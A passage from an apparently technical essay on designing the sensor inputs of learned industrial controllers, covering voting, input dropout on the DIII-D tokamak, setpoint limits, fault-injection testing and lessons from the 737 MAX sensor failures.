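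The fall from 14 successes to 2 is strong evidence that the ordinary policy depended on its cameras. The attention shares are weaker evidence. The method trained the network to spread its attention evenly, so the even shares partly show that the training worked. The network also mixes visual and language information before this point, so the two shares are not fully separate. The researchers removed only vision, so they did not check whether the policy depended on language and motor currents in those proportions.

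Suh and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained π0.5 with the scene camera sometimes blank, and it learned to attend more to the other camera. They then imposed similar attention shares on a model without that training. This raised its success rate with the scene camera blank only from 22.0% to 26.7%, while the trained model reached 94.7%. The trained model had evidently learned something not reflected in its attention shares.

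In the robot study, a more direct measure is how far the commands jumped when a plan made without vision arrived. Under ordinary training, the jump was on average 3.12 times as large as with a normal plan, compared with 2.29 times under the targeted method. The targeted policy therefore still reacted to losing its cameras, but less sharply.

The study had only five trials per task in each condition, and five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate of 55%. On the unplugging task, the targeted policy succeeded five times with vision loss and three times without it, a difference that is most likely chance. With every input working, it also failed all five attempts to close the zipper, while the ordinary policy succeeded three times. Less reliance on vision may have made precise grasping harder, though Shikada and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They also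 do not claim to have shown that the balanced attention caused the robustness.

### When an input disappears half the time

How the network combines its inputs may matter as much as how heavily it depends on them. In *From Pixels to Cooperation*, Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025) trained two simulated agents to find a beacon in a maze. One agent could see the walls but not the beacon, and the other could only hear the beacon. One model combined their information with attention, while a simpler one concatenated it, joining the two sets of numbers end to end.

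With both inputs working, the attention model succeeded in 91.4% of attempts and the concatenating model in 82.1%. When the researchers set the sound to zero in a random half of the steps, the attention model still succeeded in 85.2% of attempts, but the concatenating model's success rate fell to 30.9%.

Akin and colleagues credit the attention model's memory, which carries forward an estimate of the beacon's position. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the concatenating model had the same kind of memory and differed only in how it combined the inputs. Perhaps the sudden zeros corrupted the concatenating model's memory, but the experiment did not test this. Results from one simulated maze are also weak evidence for preferring one design over another.

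The test also understates how much the attention model depended on sound. When each step has an even chance of silence, the average gap lasts two steps, and a gap of ten or more is rare. A model can bridge such gaps by using sound from a few steps earlier. But a broken microphone usually stays broken, and a version of the model trained without any sound never reached the beacon.

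## Designing the inputs of a learned controller

An engineer who finds that a learned controller depends on one thermometer can do something about it before the network, inside it or after it. Four designs cover most of the options:

| Design | What it protects against | What it loses | How engineers can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote first, then give the network one value | One wrong reading out of three, whatever the size of the error | Real differences between the sensors | Prove the voting rule on paper, then test the network with one temperature input |
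| Give the network every raw reading and train it with input dropout | Missing readings | Any guarantee about wrong readings | Test a sample of the possible faults |
| Give the network the voted value plus signals about the sensors' health | One wrong reading, and carrying on as normal after it | Little, if the health signals are right | As for voting first, plus every combination of health signals |
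| Let the network adjust only setpoints, within limits | Bad decisions by the network, whatever the cause | Speed and some efficiency | Check that the plant is safe at each limit |

### Voting before the network

With a median selector in front of the network, one wrong thermometer out of three can't move the network's input outside the range of the two good readings. An engineer can prove this without knowing the network's weights.

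A network that receives only the median reading cannot use the differences between sensors. If the thermometer near the top of the reactor warms before the others, the stirring may be poor, but the median hides this. Using the median also loses the small gain in accuracy from giving the best thermometer more weight.

Voting also works only for quantities measured by several sensors. A network that receives a voted temperature and a single feed-flow reading may still depend heavily on the feed-flow reading.

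Some machines can't use sensor voting. A tokamak can have more than a hundred magnetic sensors, but each measures the field at a different place, so their readings differ even when all the sensors work, and the median isn't meaningful. Input dropout was designed for this kind of problem.

### The DIII-D experiment

DIII-D is a research tokamak in San Diego. Its coils hold a plasma in shape, and the control system has to infer that shape from magnetic measurements. The conventional system first reconstructs the plasma's boundary, then a controller called isoflux adjusts the coils. When sensors fail, staff have to change the reconstruction's settings by hand between experiments.

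In May 2026 Sorokin and colleagues described a single network that replaces both stages. It receives 146 numbers: readings from 71 magnetic probes and 43 flux loops, 20 coil currents, the plasma current and 11 numbers that describe the desired shape. It sends commands directly to the coils' power supplies. They trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to raise a score. The 120 target shapes came from records of past experiments.

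At the start of each simulated training run, each of the 114 probe and loop readings had a 30% chance of being hidden. A hidden reading stayed at its average value for the whole run. The network received no signal indicating which readings were hidden and had to infer this from the pattern of readings.

On the real machine, 33 of the 114 sensors were out of use. The researchers tested several versions of the controller in the simulator with those 33 disabled. The table also gives the error in the x-point, the place at the bottom of the plasma where its magnetic boundary crosses itself.

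| Sensors hidden in training | Mean shape error | Mean x-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly those 33 | 3.4 cm | 2.0 cm |
| None | 4.0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 10% at random | 5.4 cm | Not given |
| 30% at random | 4.1 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 50% at random | 3.9 cm | Very large on some shapes |

With 50% dropout, the average shape error was slightly lower than with 30%, but the controller failed to hold some shapes. In those cases, the plasma lost its x-point and touched the wall. The version with 70% dropout had the same problem.

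Sorokin and colleagues conclude that hiding 30% of the sensors during training suits this machine. The resulting controller does 0.7 cm worse than one trained for exactly those sensors, but nobody has to know in advance which sensors will fail. The 30% rate makes sense because it hides about 34 of the 114 sensors on average, close to the 33 actually missing. A 10% rate would hide only about 11, and a run with 33 missing would almost never occur.

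The result for the version trained without dropout is harder to explain. It scored 4.0 cm on the same test, as good as the 30% version and better than the 10% version. The researchers report that figure while comparing other features of the design, and they don't discuss what it implies for dropout. Each version came from a single training run, so differences of about a centimetre may be luck. The evidence that dropout helped with the 33 real failures is therefore weak. Dropout could still be valuable for other sets of missing sensors, but the researchers didn't include the version without it in those tests.

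### Which magnetic sensors mattered

The network also predicts how far the plasma is from its target shape. The researchers ranked the sensors by how strongly each reading affects that prediction. The most influential sensors were close to the points that define the target shape, particularly along the inner wall, where the gap between plasma and wall is smallest.

No single sensor dominated. The scores fell gradually, with the highest about 17 times the lowest among the leading channels. The overall order hardly changed with the dropout rate, but the order of the top 60 inputs was less stable, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.90. The ranking applies to the network's shape prediction, and its coil commands may respond differently.

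The ranking helped to choose sensors. With about half of them available, the 30% version had a shape error of 5.7 cm if it kept the highest-ranked ones and 8.1 cm if it kept a random selection. The controller accepts any subset but doesn't perform equally well on all of them, and losing a random half of the sensors roughly doubled its error.

Engineers cannot test every subset, because there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 33 sensors out of 114. They can only test a sample, which may not include an unlucky combination such as the loss of every sensor along one stretch of wall.

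### On the real machine

The controller then operated in two experiments on DIII-D. In one, it moved the x-point 5 cm inwards. The other compared two plasmas whose target centres differed by 2.5 cm. Staff identified the broken sensors beforehand, and the set of broken sensors stayed the same throughout each experiment, so no sensor failed while the controller was working.

The researchers also ran the learned controller and isoflux in a second simulator with the same targets. Each cell gives the shape error, then the x-point error, in centimetres.

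| Task | Learned, simulator | Isoflux, simulator | Learned, real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one position | 4.5 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 3.4 / 6.9 |
| Before moving the x-point | 3.4 / 2.5 | 2.7 / 1.4 | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| After moving the x-point | 3.7 / 2.6 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 4.2 |

Isoflux had the lower shape error in all three tasks. Sorokin and colleagues note that engineers had tuned it for this operating point, and they see tolerance of missing sensors as the learned controller's advantage. That is plausible, but a fair test would disable the same sensors for both controllers, and they report no such comparison.

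The 6.9 cm error deserves the most attention because it appeared consistently and neither simulator predicted it. The researchers suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a systematic offset. The conventional reconstruction has been calibrated to compensate for that offset, but the network learned from simulated readings that didn't have it.

This is only a possible explanation, and one result does not fit it well. During the same experiment, the network's estimate of the plasma boundary was within about 1.4 cm of the conventional reconstruction. However, that comparison measures the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, so it could miss an x-point displaced along the boundary. The plasma kept its intended configuration throughout.

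If the explanation is right, the controller coped with 33 missing sensors and had trouble with working sensors that were slightly wrong.

### Why missing readings are poor practice for wrong ones

A version of the cooled reactor with three thermometers makes the difference easy to calculate. Let *x* be how far the true temperature is from its average of 85 °C, and let the network estimate *x* as a weighted sum of the three readings' deviations. During training, each reading is hidden with probability *p*. As on DIII-D, a hidden reading takes its average value and the training divides the others by 1 − *p* to compensate. If *S* is the sum of the weights, the expected squared error is:

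*x*² [(1 − *S*)² + (*p*/(1 − *p*)) (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²)]

For a given total, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when the weights are equal, so dropout spreads the dependence across the inputs. At *p* = 30%, the best weights are about 0.29 each, whereas training for accuracy produced weights of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09.

If one thermometer then reads 15 °C low, the estimate falls by 4.4 °C. That is much better than a fall of 12.3 °C, but a median would hardly change.

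The protection also causes an error when the sensors are working correctly. The weights add up to only 0.875, so a true rise of 10 °C registers as 8.75 °C.

A deep network can do better than a weighted sum. It might learn that a reading stuck at exactly its average is missing and ignore it. But nothing about a false reading of 70 °C shows that it is false, and training did not teach the network to distrust it. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al., 2025) likewise criticizes dropout methods in general for usually ignoring which sensors to exclude or assuming that the controller already knows.

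Memory has the same limit, in that it helps a controller handle missing readings but not false ones. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) trained simulated robots that carry an estimate of their surroundings from one step to the next. With half of all observations missing at random, these robots kept 65% to 80% of their best performance, while simpler designs kept only 10% to 30%. When a reading is false rather than missing, nothing signals to the robot that it should rely on its memory instead.

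Engineers can also include faulty readings in the training, with offsets, drift and stuck values in one or several sensors. This should push the network towards something like a median of the readings. The extra training is worth doing where voting is impossible, as on a tokamak. On the reactor, it would take a lot of computing time to approximate a rule that can be written in one line, and engineers would still have to test the trained network by sampling.

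So input dropout is suitable where sensors measure different things, detected failures are common, and the machine has to keep running without the failed sensors, but it does not replace voting.

### Adding the sensors' health

A voted value does not show whether any sensor is faulty, so the written logic can also give the controller the spread between the three readings, a flag for each detected failure and the time since each sensor last gave a good reading. The controller could then run the reactor more cautiously until somebody repairs the fault.

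*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, describes a method that predicts a faulty sensor's reading from healthy sensors at the same moment, and notes that the method requires redundant sensing.

Records from a healthy plant create a second problem, because the flags in them are almost always set to "good". The network's weights for a "bad" flag therefore stay close to their random initial values. When a real fault sets the flag, the valve might open, close or do nothing. The engineer has to simulate faults during training and set the flags to match.

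The health signals can also be false. If a loose connection sets a flag when there is no fault, a badly trained network could react more strongly than it would to a real one. Three flags have only eight combinations, so an engineer can test all of them across the operating range. It's safer still to handle the flags outside the network, with written logic that restricts what the network may do. Engineers then don't have to find out what the network learned about the flags.

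### Adjusting setpoints only

In the fourth design, a conventional controller still operates the valve, and the network only proposes the controller's setpoint. Suppose the reactor's network may choose any setpoint from 83 to 86 °C. With the gain of 2 used throughout, a jump from one end of that range to the other immediately closes the valve by 3 percentage points. A network with direct control of the valve could close it by all 50 percentage points.

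This design is by far the easiest of the four to verify. The engineer only has to show that the reactor is safe at 83 °C, at 86 °C and during any movement between them, and no longer needs to know why the network might choose badly.

But the limits apply only to the network's output, so they don't correct errors in the conventional controller's input. If that controller relies on a single thermometer that reads 15 °C low, a setpoint between 83 and 86 °C keeps the contents between 98 and 101 °C, or lets them run away. Engineers who add a learned layer on top of an unvoted loop limit the risk from the network but still depend on a single sensor.

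Some researchers let the network adjust the conventional controller's tuning instead. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a learned agent adjusts the parameters of a fixed chemical recipe and of its controllers, within a range that experts have certified. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) used learned agents to find good parameters, then gave those parameters to a simple tuned controller. Adjusting the tuning also gives the network influence over the process. Raising the gain from 2 to 6, for example, would triple how far a false reading immediately moves the reactor's valve. The certified range therefore has to be safe when the reading is false as well as when it is true.

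A supervisory layer can also check whether the network's action meets conditions for stability and safety before accepting it. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes one that switches to a fallback controller if the action fails the check. The check still depends on measurements, so if the layer receives the same false 70 °C as the network, closing the cooling valve will appear safe. Supplying the voted value to this layer is therefore at least as important as supplying it to the network.

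### The argument for fewer sensors

All four designs make sense only if more measurements are worth having. Tesla has argued the opposite for cars. In 2021 it stopped fitting radar to new cars in North America and relied on cameras. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, make a car less safe because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras.

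Tesla had evidence for its complaint about radar. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, showed examples of the radar repeatedly losing track of a car braking hard ahead while the cameras followed it. He later added that every extra type of sensor needs its own supply chain, calibration and software, and takes engineers' time away from the others. Both points are reasonable. A poor sensor can be worse than none if the software relies on it, and good sensors can also hurt performance, as with the robot policies that did 15.8% worse with an extra input.

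Musk's question about which sensor to trust is the ordinary problem of conflicting readings, and it has the usual solutions. The car can follow the reading that implies more danger, slow down, or hand over to a safer mode. Removing the radar ends the disagreement, but it doesn't correct the cameras if they are wrong, and it leaves nothing to reveal their error.

Low sun, fog and dust can also impair several cameras at once. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into four crashes in which Teslas using the company's driver-assistance software entered areas of poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation doesn't establish what caused the crashes, but a different type of sensor could help when poor visibility impairs cameras.

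Musk cited Waymo's robotaxis as an example, arguing that sensor conflicts kept them off highways. Waymo, which uses cameras, radar and lidar, began taking public passengers on freeways that November. This refutes his example, but it doesn't prove that lidar made freeway service possible.

Software can also learn which sensors to rely on. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained a simulated driver that predicts its next observation. When the sensor readings differ sharply from the prediction, it searches for the subset of sensors that fits best and acts on that subset. With up to five sensors corrupted, it generally outperformed a version that had only dropout training. At least one sensor always remained clean, and the faults were conspicuous, such as glare, noise and blocked views. Such a method could miss a slow drift, because the readings would differ little from the prediction at any moment.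 It could also discard a working sensor that detects a child running into the road, because that event is unexpected too. It therefore needs very careful testing before it is allowed to discard a sensor.

In the DIII-D results, the versions trained with 50% and 70% dropout performed best with fewer than all 114 sensors, which seems to give slight support to Tesla. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the least important sensors acted as noise, but a simpler explanation is that these networks had never been trained with the full set.

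Tesla's argument against adding another sensor is strongest when the network is left to learn from training how to handle disagreements between sensors, and much weaker when a written rule covers them. The cooled reactor could use such a rule from its first day of operation.

### Learned controllers in working plants

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) argues that learned controllers are rare in process plants because of a lack of certification. It proposes a procedure that approves a learned controller only if the chance of a wrong approval is low enough, and otherwise keeps a conventional one. The approval applies only to the conditions tested, so if the tests include no false sensor readings, it is not evidence that the controller can handle them.

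A few plants already use learned controllers. The best documented case is a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. A learned controller from Yokogawa, an industrial control systems maker, now sets the valves.

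The companies introduced it in stages:

1. They trained it in a simulator of the plant.
2. They compared its decisions with past operating data and then with live data.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. In January 2022 it took direct control for 35 days, and ENEOS adopted it permanently in 2023.

It has now run for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control.

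Much about the fallback is public. An ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Written rules limit the controller's actions, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop the controller and return to conventional control. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

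The public accounts don't list the controller's sensors, state whether any are redundant, or describe what happens when a reading is wrong but valid. ENEOS may well have good checks that it hasn't published. The accounts all come from the companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, so four years without model-related problems is the companies' own assessment. Even so, the choice of task was sensible. People had been setting these valves every 15 minutes, so the process is slow enough for them to take over again.

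Yokogawa's second, larger public example is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned agents jointly control the unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that engineers tested the agents in a simulator under a wide range of disturbances and at their operating limits, and left the plant's interlocks intact. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* gives a similar account. Neither article describes tests with false sensor readings.

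*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's data-centre cooling system, which takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including a local control system that checks each action against its own limits, a confidence estimate for each action and written rules as a backup. The eight mechanisms concern the actions, the connection or the fallback, and none directly checks a sensor. The confidence estimate might catch some sensor faults, since false readings can produce unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

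Google's later work on two large buildings is a good example of the setpoint design. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) gave a learned agent 50 measurements and let it choose 12 settings for the cooling plant, including setpoints and which machines to run. The agent discarded any option that it predicted would break a limit. The building's own control system then checked the choice and could modify it or return to its normal rules. Energy use fell by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

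Luo and colleagues retrained the agent every day on all the data collected up to that point. If a sensor drifts, its false readings enter the training data, and the agent gradually learns to treat them as normal. Operators who retrain a controller need to check the sensors before they add each new batch of data.

### What the guidance asks of inputs

The most relevant official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It asks plant owners to:

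- record and monitor what goes into and comes out of each AI component;
- set thresholds for safe behaviour, and for returning to non-AI control when the AI falls short of them;
- use safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors or changes of state to bring in a person where AI actively changes the control logic;
- train operators to check the AI's output against other sources, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors.

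The guidance is voluntary. It sets no minimum number of sensors and no voting rule, so a plant could follow it and still give its controller a single thermometer. Its most relevant request is for alternative sensors, but these are mainly meant to help people judge the AI's output. A check between the sensor and the network would test each reading before the network used it.

Functional safety standards, which cover equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, are less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no binding requirements.

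A technical specification with the same title is due to add requirements. It will cover both arrangements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples.

Until those requirements are in place, the second arrangement is much easier to defend, because a conventional protective function still has to meet the existing rules on fault tolerance and independence, whatever kind of controller it guards.

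### An input design for the reactor

The cooled reactor can combine voting with limited setpoints. This design keeps the separate protection described earlier and gives the control system three thermometers instead of one. Based on the earlier figures, the extra thermometers make a wrong control input about 20 times rarer.

| Signal | How the system treats it | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Three control thermocouples in separate pockets | Takes the median | The conventional controller and the network |
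| Feed flow, cooling-water flow and two water temperatures | Checks the range of each | The network and the heat balance |
| The network's setpoint | Limits it to 83–86 °C and to 0.5 °C a minute | The conventional controller |
| Two protective resistance thermometers | Acts if either is too high (1oo2) | The shutdown function only |

The upper limit of 86 °C follows from the earlier assumptions that the cooling is still sufficient at 92 °C and that the system reports a disagreement of more than 6 °C. If two thermocouples both read low by just under 6 °C, the median is wrong and no alarm sounds, but at a setpoint of 86 °C the contents stay just below 92 °C.

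The network's other inputs are still not voted on, which is acceptable here. If the feed-flow meter gives a false value, the network can at worst choose 83 or 86 °C. The owner should confirm that both temperatures are safe, including that a reactor at 83 °C doesn't build up too much unreacted material.

Written logic handles every sensor fault:

- **A thermocouple reports a failure.** The setpoint returns to a fixed 85 °C, and the controller uses the higher of the two remaining readings until technicians repair the third.
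- **One reading is more than 6 °C below the median for five seconds.** The setpoint returns to 85 °C, an alarm sounds and the controller keeps using the median.
- **One reading is more than 6 °C above the median for five seconds.** The odd reading may be the only correct one, as it was on XL Airways 888T. The controller switches to it, and the feed stops.
- **Another of the network's inputs fails or leaves its range, or the network stops responding.** The setpoint returns to 85 °C.
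- **The heat balance differs from the median by more than 5 °C in steady running.** An alarm tells the operators to investigate. Fouling can also cause this, so the system takes no action by itself.

Stopping the feed for a single high reading will sometimes be a mistake. If each thermocouple has one undetected failure per million hours and half of those failures give high readings, a mistaken stop happens about once in 76 years. That is acceptable because the same rule catches two thermocouples that fail low together.

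After any of these faults, only an operator can return control to the network, and only once the cause is known. The system records the network's inputs and setpoints so that engineers can reconstruct what happened. They retrain the network only on data from periods when the thermocouples agreed with each other and with a recently calibrated reference.

The network never has to run with a missing sensor, so it needs no input dropout. The reactor loses only a little efficiency when it goes back to 85 °C for a few days. The problem is harder to avoid at DIII-D, where a third of the sensors may be out of use for a whole experiment.

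The shutdown function uses no input from the network or the control thermocouples. It could act at 95 °C if a heat calculation shows that its separate cooling valve can still control the reaction from that temperature.

An owner who wants larger savings will probably ask for a wider range than three degrees. Raising the upper limit requires better agreement between the thermocouples. If the engineers can reduce the disagreement threshold from 6 to 4 °C without constant false alarms, the upper limit can rise from 86 to 88 °C.

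## Testing the design and keeping the redundancy real

The reactor's new input design has not been built, and some of its rules would run for the first time when a sensor breaks. Engineers can test these rules earlier through fault injection, which means deliberately feeding the system false readings and recording the result. They also have to make sure, year after year, that the plant still has the working sensors the design requires.

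### Where to insert the fault

Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator before the 737 MAX entered service. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause.

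This saves effort because one test seems to cover every cause. But both the test and the stabilizer safety assessment left out the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It recommended that makers of all US-certified airliners account for every alert a failure could cause.

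A better test inserts the false value at the sensor and lets it spread to everything that uses the reading. According to the FAA, the seven scenarios Boeing used to test the redesigned MAX with airline crews included sensor faults. In one, a vane's reading was off by 40 degrees. In another, a vane broke off just as the aircraft reached the speed at which pilots raise the nose for takeoff. A third used an error small enough to pass the 5.5-degree comparison.

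On the reactor, a technician can disconnect a temperature transmitter and send 9.6 mA down its wires to imitate a reading of 70 °C. This tests the wiring, the voting, the alarms and the operators' screens together, but not the thermocouple or its pocket. Engineers should run the dangerous cases on a simulator and repeat a few of them on the real vessel when it contains only water.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

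Engineers should write the pass criteria before they see any results, because it is tempting to excuse a temperature that came out only slightly too high. For the reactor, they could require that:

- the contents stay below 92 °C, and don't stay below 80 °C while the feed is running;
- no single false reading immediately closes the cooling valve by more than 5 percentage points;
- nobody has to act within 30 minutes to keep the reactor safe;
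- an alarm reports any fault that keeps making a reading wrong by more than 6 °C.

The FAA set a condition like the third one for the redesigned MAX. After any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

This condition also has a statistical reason. Boeing tested four airline crews, and each flew at least four of the seven scenarios. Even if all four crews had handled a given failure well, about half of all crews might still handle it badly. A design that relies on a fast response needs evidence from far more people than a manufacturer is likely to test.

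A small test can show that a procedure is impractical. Some foreign regulators suggested letting MAX pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in simulators with six pilots, who could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pilots could also pull the wrong breaker nearby, which could stop the shaker but create new hazards without their noticing. The FAA decided the risk outweighed the benefit.

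### A test matrix for the reactor

The reactor's design uses nine sensor signals: three control thermocouples, two protective thermometers, two flow meters and two water thermometers. Each signal can stick, go missing, drift, spike or be biased. Drifts, spikes and biases can be upward or downward, which makes eight faults per signal and 72 tests in total. A simulator can run all of them at several operating points. The table shows some of the most useful tests, including two that combine faults, with the results expected under the written rules.

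| Injected fault | Worst moment | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| One control thermocouple reads 15 °C low | Setpoint at 86 °C, most unreacted material in the vessel | Pass: the median ignores it and an alarm sounds |
| One control thermocouple sticks at 85 °C | Just before an increase in the feed | Pass: the median follows the other two |
| Two control thermocouples drift low together by 0.1 °C a minute | Setpoint at 86 °C | Fail: the contents reach 92 °C as the rule acts |
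| One control thermocouple spikes to 120 °C for four seconds in every ten | Steady running | Fail: the temperature is safe, but no alarm sounds |
| One control thermocouple goes missing, then another reads 15 °C high | Feed at its maximum | Fail: the vessel overcools while the feed runs |
| One protective thermometer sticks at 85 °C | The contents pass 95 °C | Pass: the other one triggers the shutdown |
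| The feed-flow meter reads zero | Feed at its maximum | Pass: the network can only choose 83 to 86 °C |

The design from the previous section fails three of these seven tests. When two thermocouples drift low together, the third is 6 °C above the median after an hour. By then the contents are at 92 °C, and the controller waits another five seconds before it switches to the correct reading. The heat-balance alarm sounds about ten minutes earlier, but the design can't rely on it under the third criterion. Lowering the highest setpoint to 85 °C would give a margin of one degree.

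The spikes end before the five-second timer runs out, so the system should also add up disagreements between readings over an hour. In the test with a missing thermocouple, the controller follows the false reading, which is the higher of the two remaining, and cools the contents towards 70 °C. The design needs a rule that stops the feed whenever only two thermocouples are left and they differ by more than 6 °C.

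After making these changes, the engineers need to rerun the whole test matrix, because a correction can create a new fault elsewhere, as Airbus's 1.2-second hold did on Qantas 72.

### Repeating tests after retraining

Retraining changes the network's weights but not the written rules around it. Tests of the voting, the fault rules and the shutdown therefore remain valid as long as the engineers ran them with the setpoint at its worst allowed value, because the retrained network can't output a worse one.

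The engineers need to repeat the 32 tests of the flow meters and water thermometers, which feed the network directly. They should also confirm that the setpoint limits still work and that the setpoint returns to 85 °C when the network stops responding, and check which sensors the new network depends on. If the network controlled the valve directly, they would have to repeat every test that its response could affect. A system that retrains daily, like Google's cooling agent, needs tests that run automatically before each new version takes over.

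The MAX is a parallel case involving ordinary software. An FAA board evaluated an early version of the new flight control software and provisionally found that pilots needed no flight training for it. That finding applied only if the software did not change. Boeing then modified the software several times, so the FAA and three foreign regulators evaluated the training again. They required simulator sessions, partly because the aircraft had been grounded for so long.

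### How the Lion Air sensor passed its checks

A system whose design has passed every test can still be fitted with a bad part. The angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air 610 came from another airline's 737, according to KNKT. That airline removed it in August 2017 because of faulty speed and altitude displays. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, replaced the sensor's worn vane, recalibrated the sensor and approved it for service that November. The sensor then spent most of a year in storage.

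Each sensor contains two resolvers, devices that turn the vane's angle into an electrical signal. One serves the air data unit that supplies MCAS, and the other serves the stall-warning computer. Fitting a new vane frees both resolvers from their gears, so a technician has to lock the vane at zero and turn each resolver until a meter shows 45 degrees.

Xtra's meter had a switch for absolute or relative readings. In relative mode, it subtracted a stored angle from each measurement. With a stored angle of 25 degrees, a resolver at 70 degrees would read 45. The technician would then set both resolvers 25 degrees wrong, and they would agree with each other. Testing the finished sensor with the same meter in the same mode would not reveal the error.

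Investigators reproduced this error at Xtra in December 2018, and Collins Aerospace, the sensor's maker, did so again two months later. These tests showed only that the error was possible, and nobody identified any part of the sensor in the wreckage. The repair manual specified a meter without a relative mode but allowed equivalent meters. Xtra had written a justification for using its own meter, and the local FAA office had accepted that justification.

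Engineers in Denpasar still had to check the sensor on the aircraft. They did not have the recommended test fixture, so they used an approved alternative. They moved the vane to its top, middle and bottom positions and read the angle on a computer. Boeing and the NTSB later tried this method with a sensor deliberately set about 33 degrees off. With the vane in the middle, the computer showed −31.9 degrees, well outside the limit of ±5 degrees. An error of 21 degrees should have been just as obvious.

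The Denpasar engineer recorded no readings. The engineer later gave investigators photographs, but one, of the captain's display, was taken before the part arrived, and those of the test computer showed a different aircraft, so it is unclear whether anyone performed the test properly. An electronic self-test reported no current faults, but it would have done the same for a wrong reading that looked valid.

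The sensor the engineers removed had a broken connection in one resolver that opened when the sensor was below about 60 °C. The electronics had repeatedly reported the fault. In effect, the repair replaced a detected failure with a valid but wrong reading.

Collins has since added a final independent check for bias to the repair manual. The FAA also required operators to test both sensors on every MAX with a fixture before the aircraft returned to service. In October 2019 it revoked Xtra's repair certificate. The FAA (2019) cited problems with which parts the shop could repair and how it kept that list, so the decision doesn't establish how the sensor became miscalibrated. Xtra settled but disagreed with the findings, according to Reuters' *U.S. FAA revokes certification of Xtra Aerospace after Lion Air crash* (2019).

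To catch a mistake like this on the reactor, a technician should calibrate the three control thermocouples, then check at least one against a reference that wasn't used in the calibration and record the reading.

### What 2oo3 becomes with one sensor out

Technicians often have to bypass a sensor, which means making the protective function ignore it, so that they can work on it without shutting down the plant. What remains of a 2oo3 group depends on how the logic counts the absent sensor:

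- If it counts as no vote, the group becomes 2oo2, because both remaining sensors have to call for a shutdown.
- If it counts as a vote for shutdown, the group becomes 1oo2, because either remaining sensor is enough.

The next table shows how the first option affects the yearly average, using the earlier figures of one dangerous failure per million hours, yearly tests and a *β* of 5%.

| Time per year with one sensor out | Emergencies missed |
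|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,500 |
| 72 hours | 1 in 2,800 |
| Two weeks | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three months | 1 in 430 |
| All year | 1 in 120 |

A three-day repair hardly affects the average risk of failure, but a forgotten bypass can. After about a month, the average for the sensors alone no longer meets SIL 3. The risk while the sensor is out is also much higher than the average, at 1 in 120 from the first hour. During that time, the group lacks the fault tolerance of one that SIL 3 requires.

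Technicians can reduce this risk by testing the other two sensors before they remove the third. If both work, the chance of missing an emergency over the next 72 hours averages about 1 in 14,000. Switching to 1oo2 for a short repair also carries little risk of a false shutdown, about 1 in 7,000 over 72 hours. A plant may still prefer 2oo2 because a technician who touches the wrong wire under 1oo2 shuts everything down. That is a fair reason to use 2oo2 during a few hours' work, but a poor reason to leave the bypass in place over a weekend.

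The reactor has only two protective thermometers. When one is out of service, the reactor depends on a single sensor that misses one emergency in 230, but the protective function as a whole must miss no more than one in 900. The owner could allow 72 hours for the repair and stop the feed if it isn't finished by then.

An airline's minimum equipment list states which items may be broken when an aircraft departs. The list for the 737 MAX used to allow a flight with one of the two flight control computers out of action. The redesign needs both computers to check each other's trim commands, so the FAA removed that permission.

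### Buncefield

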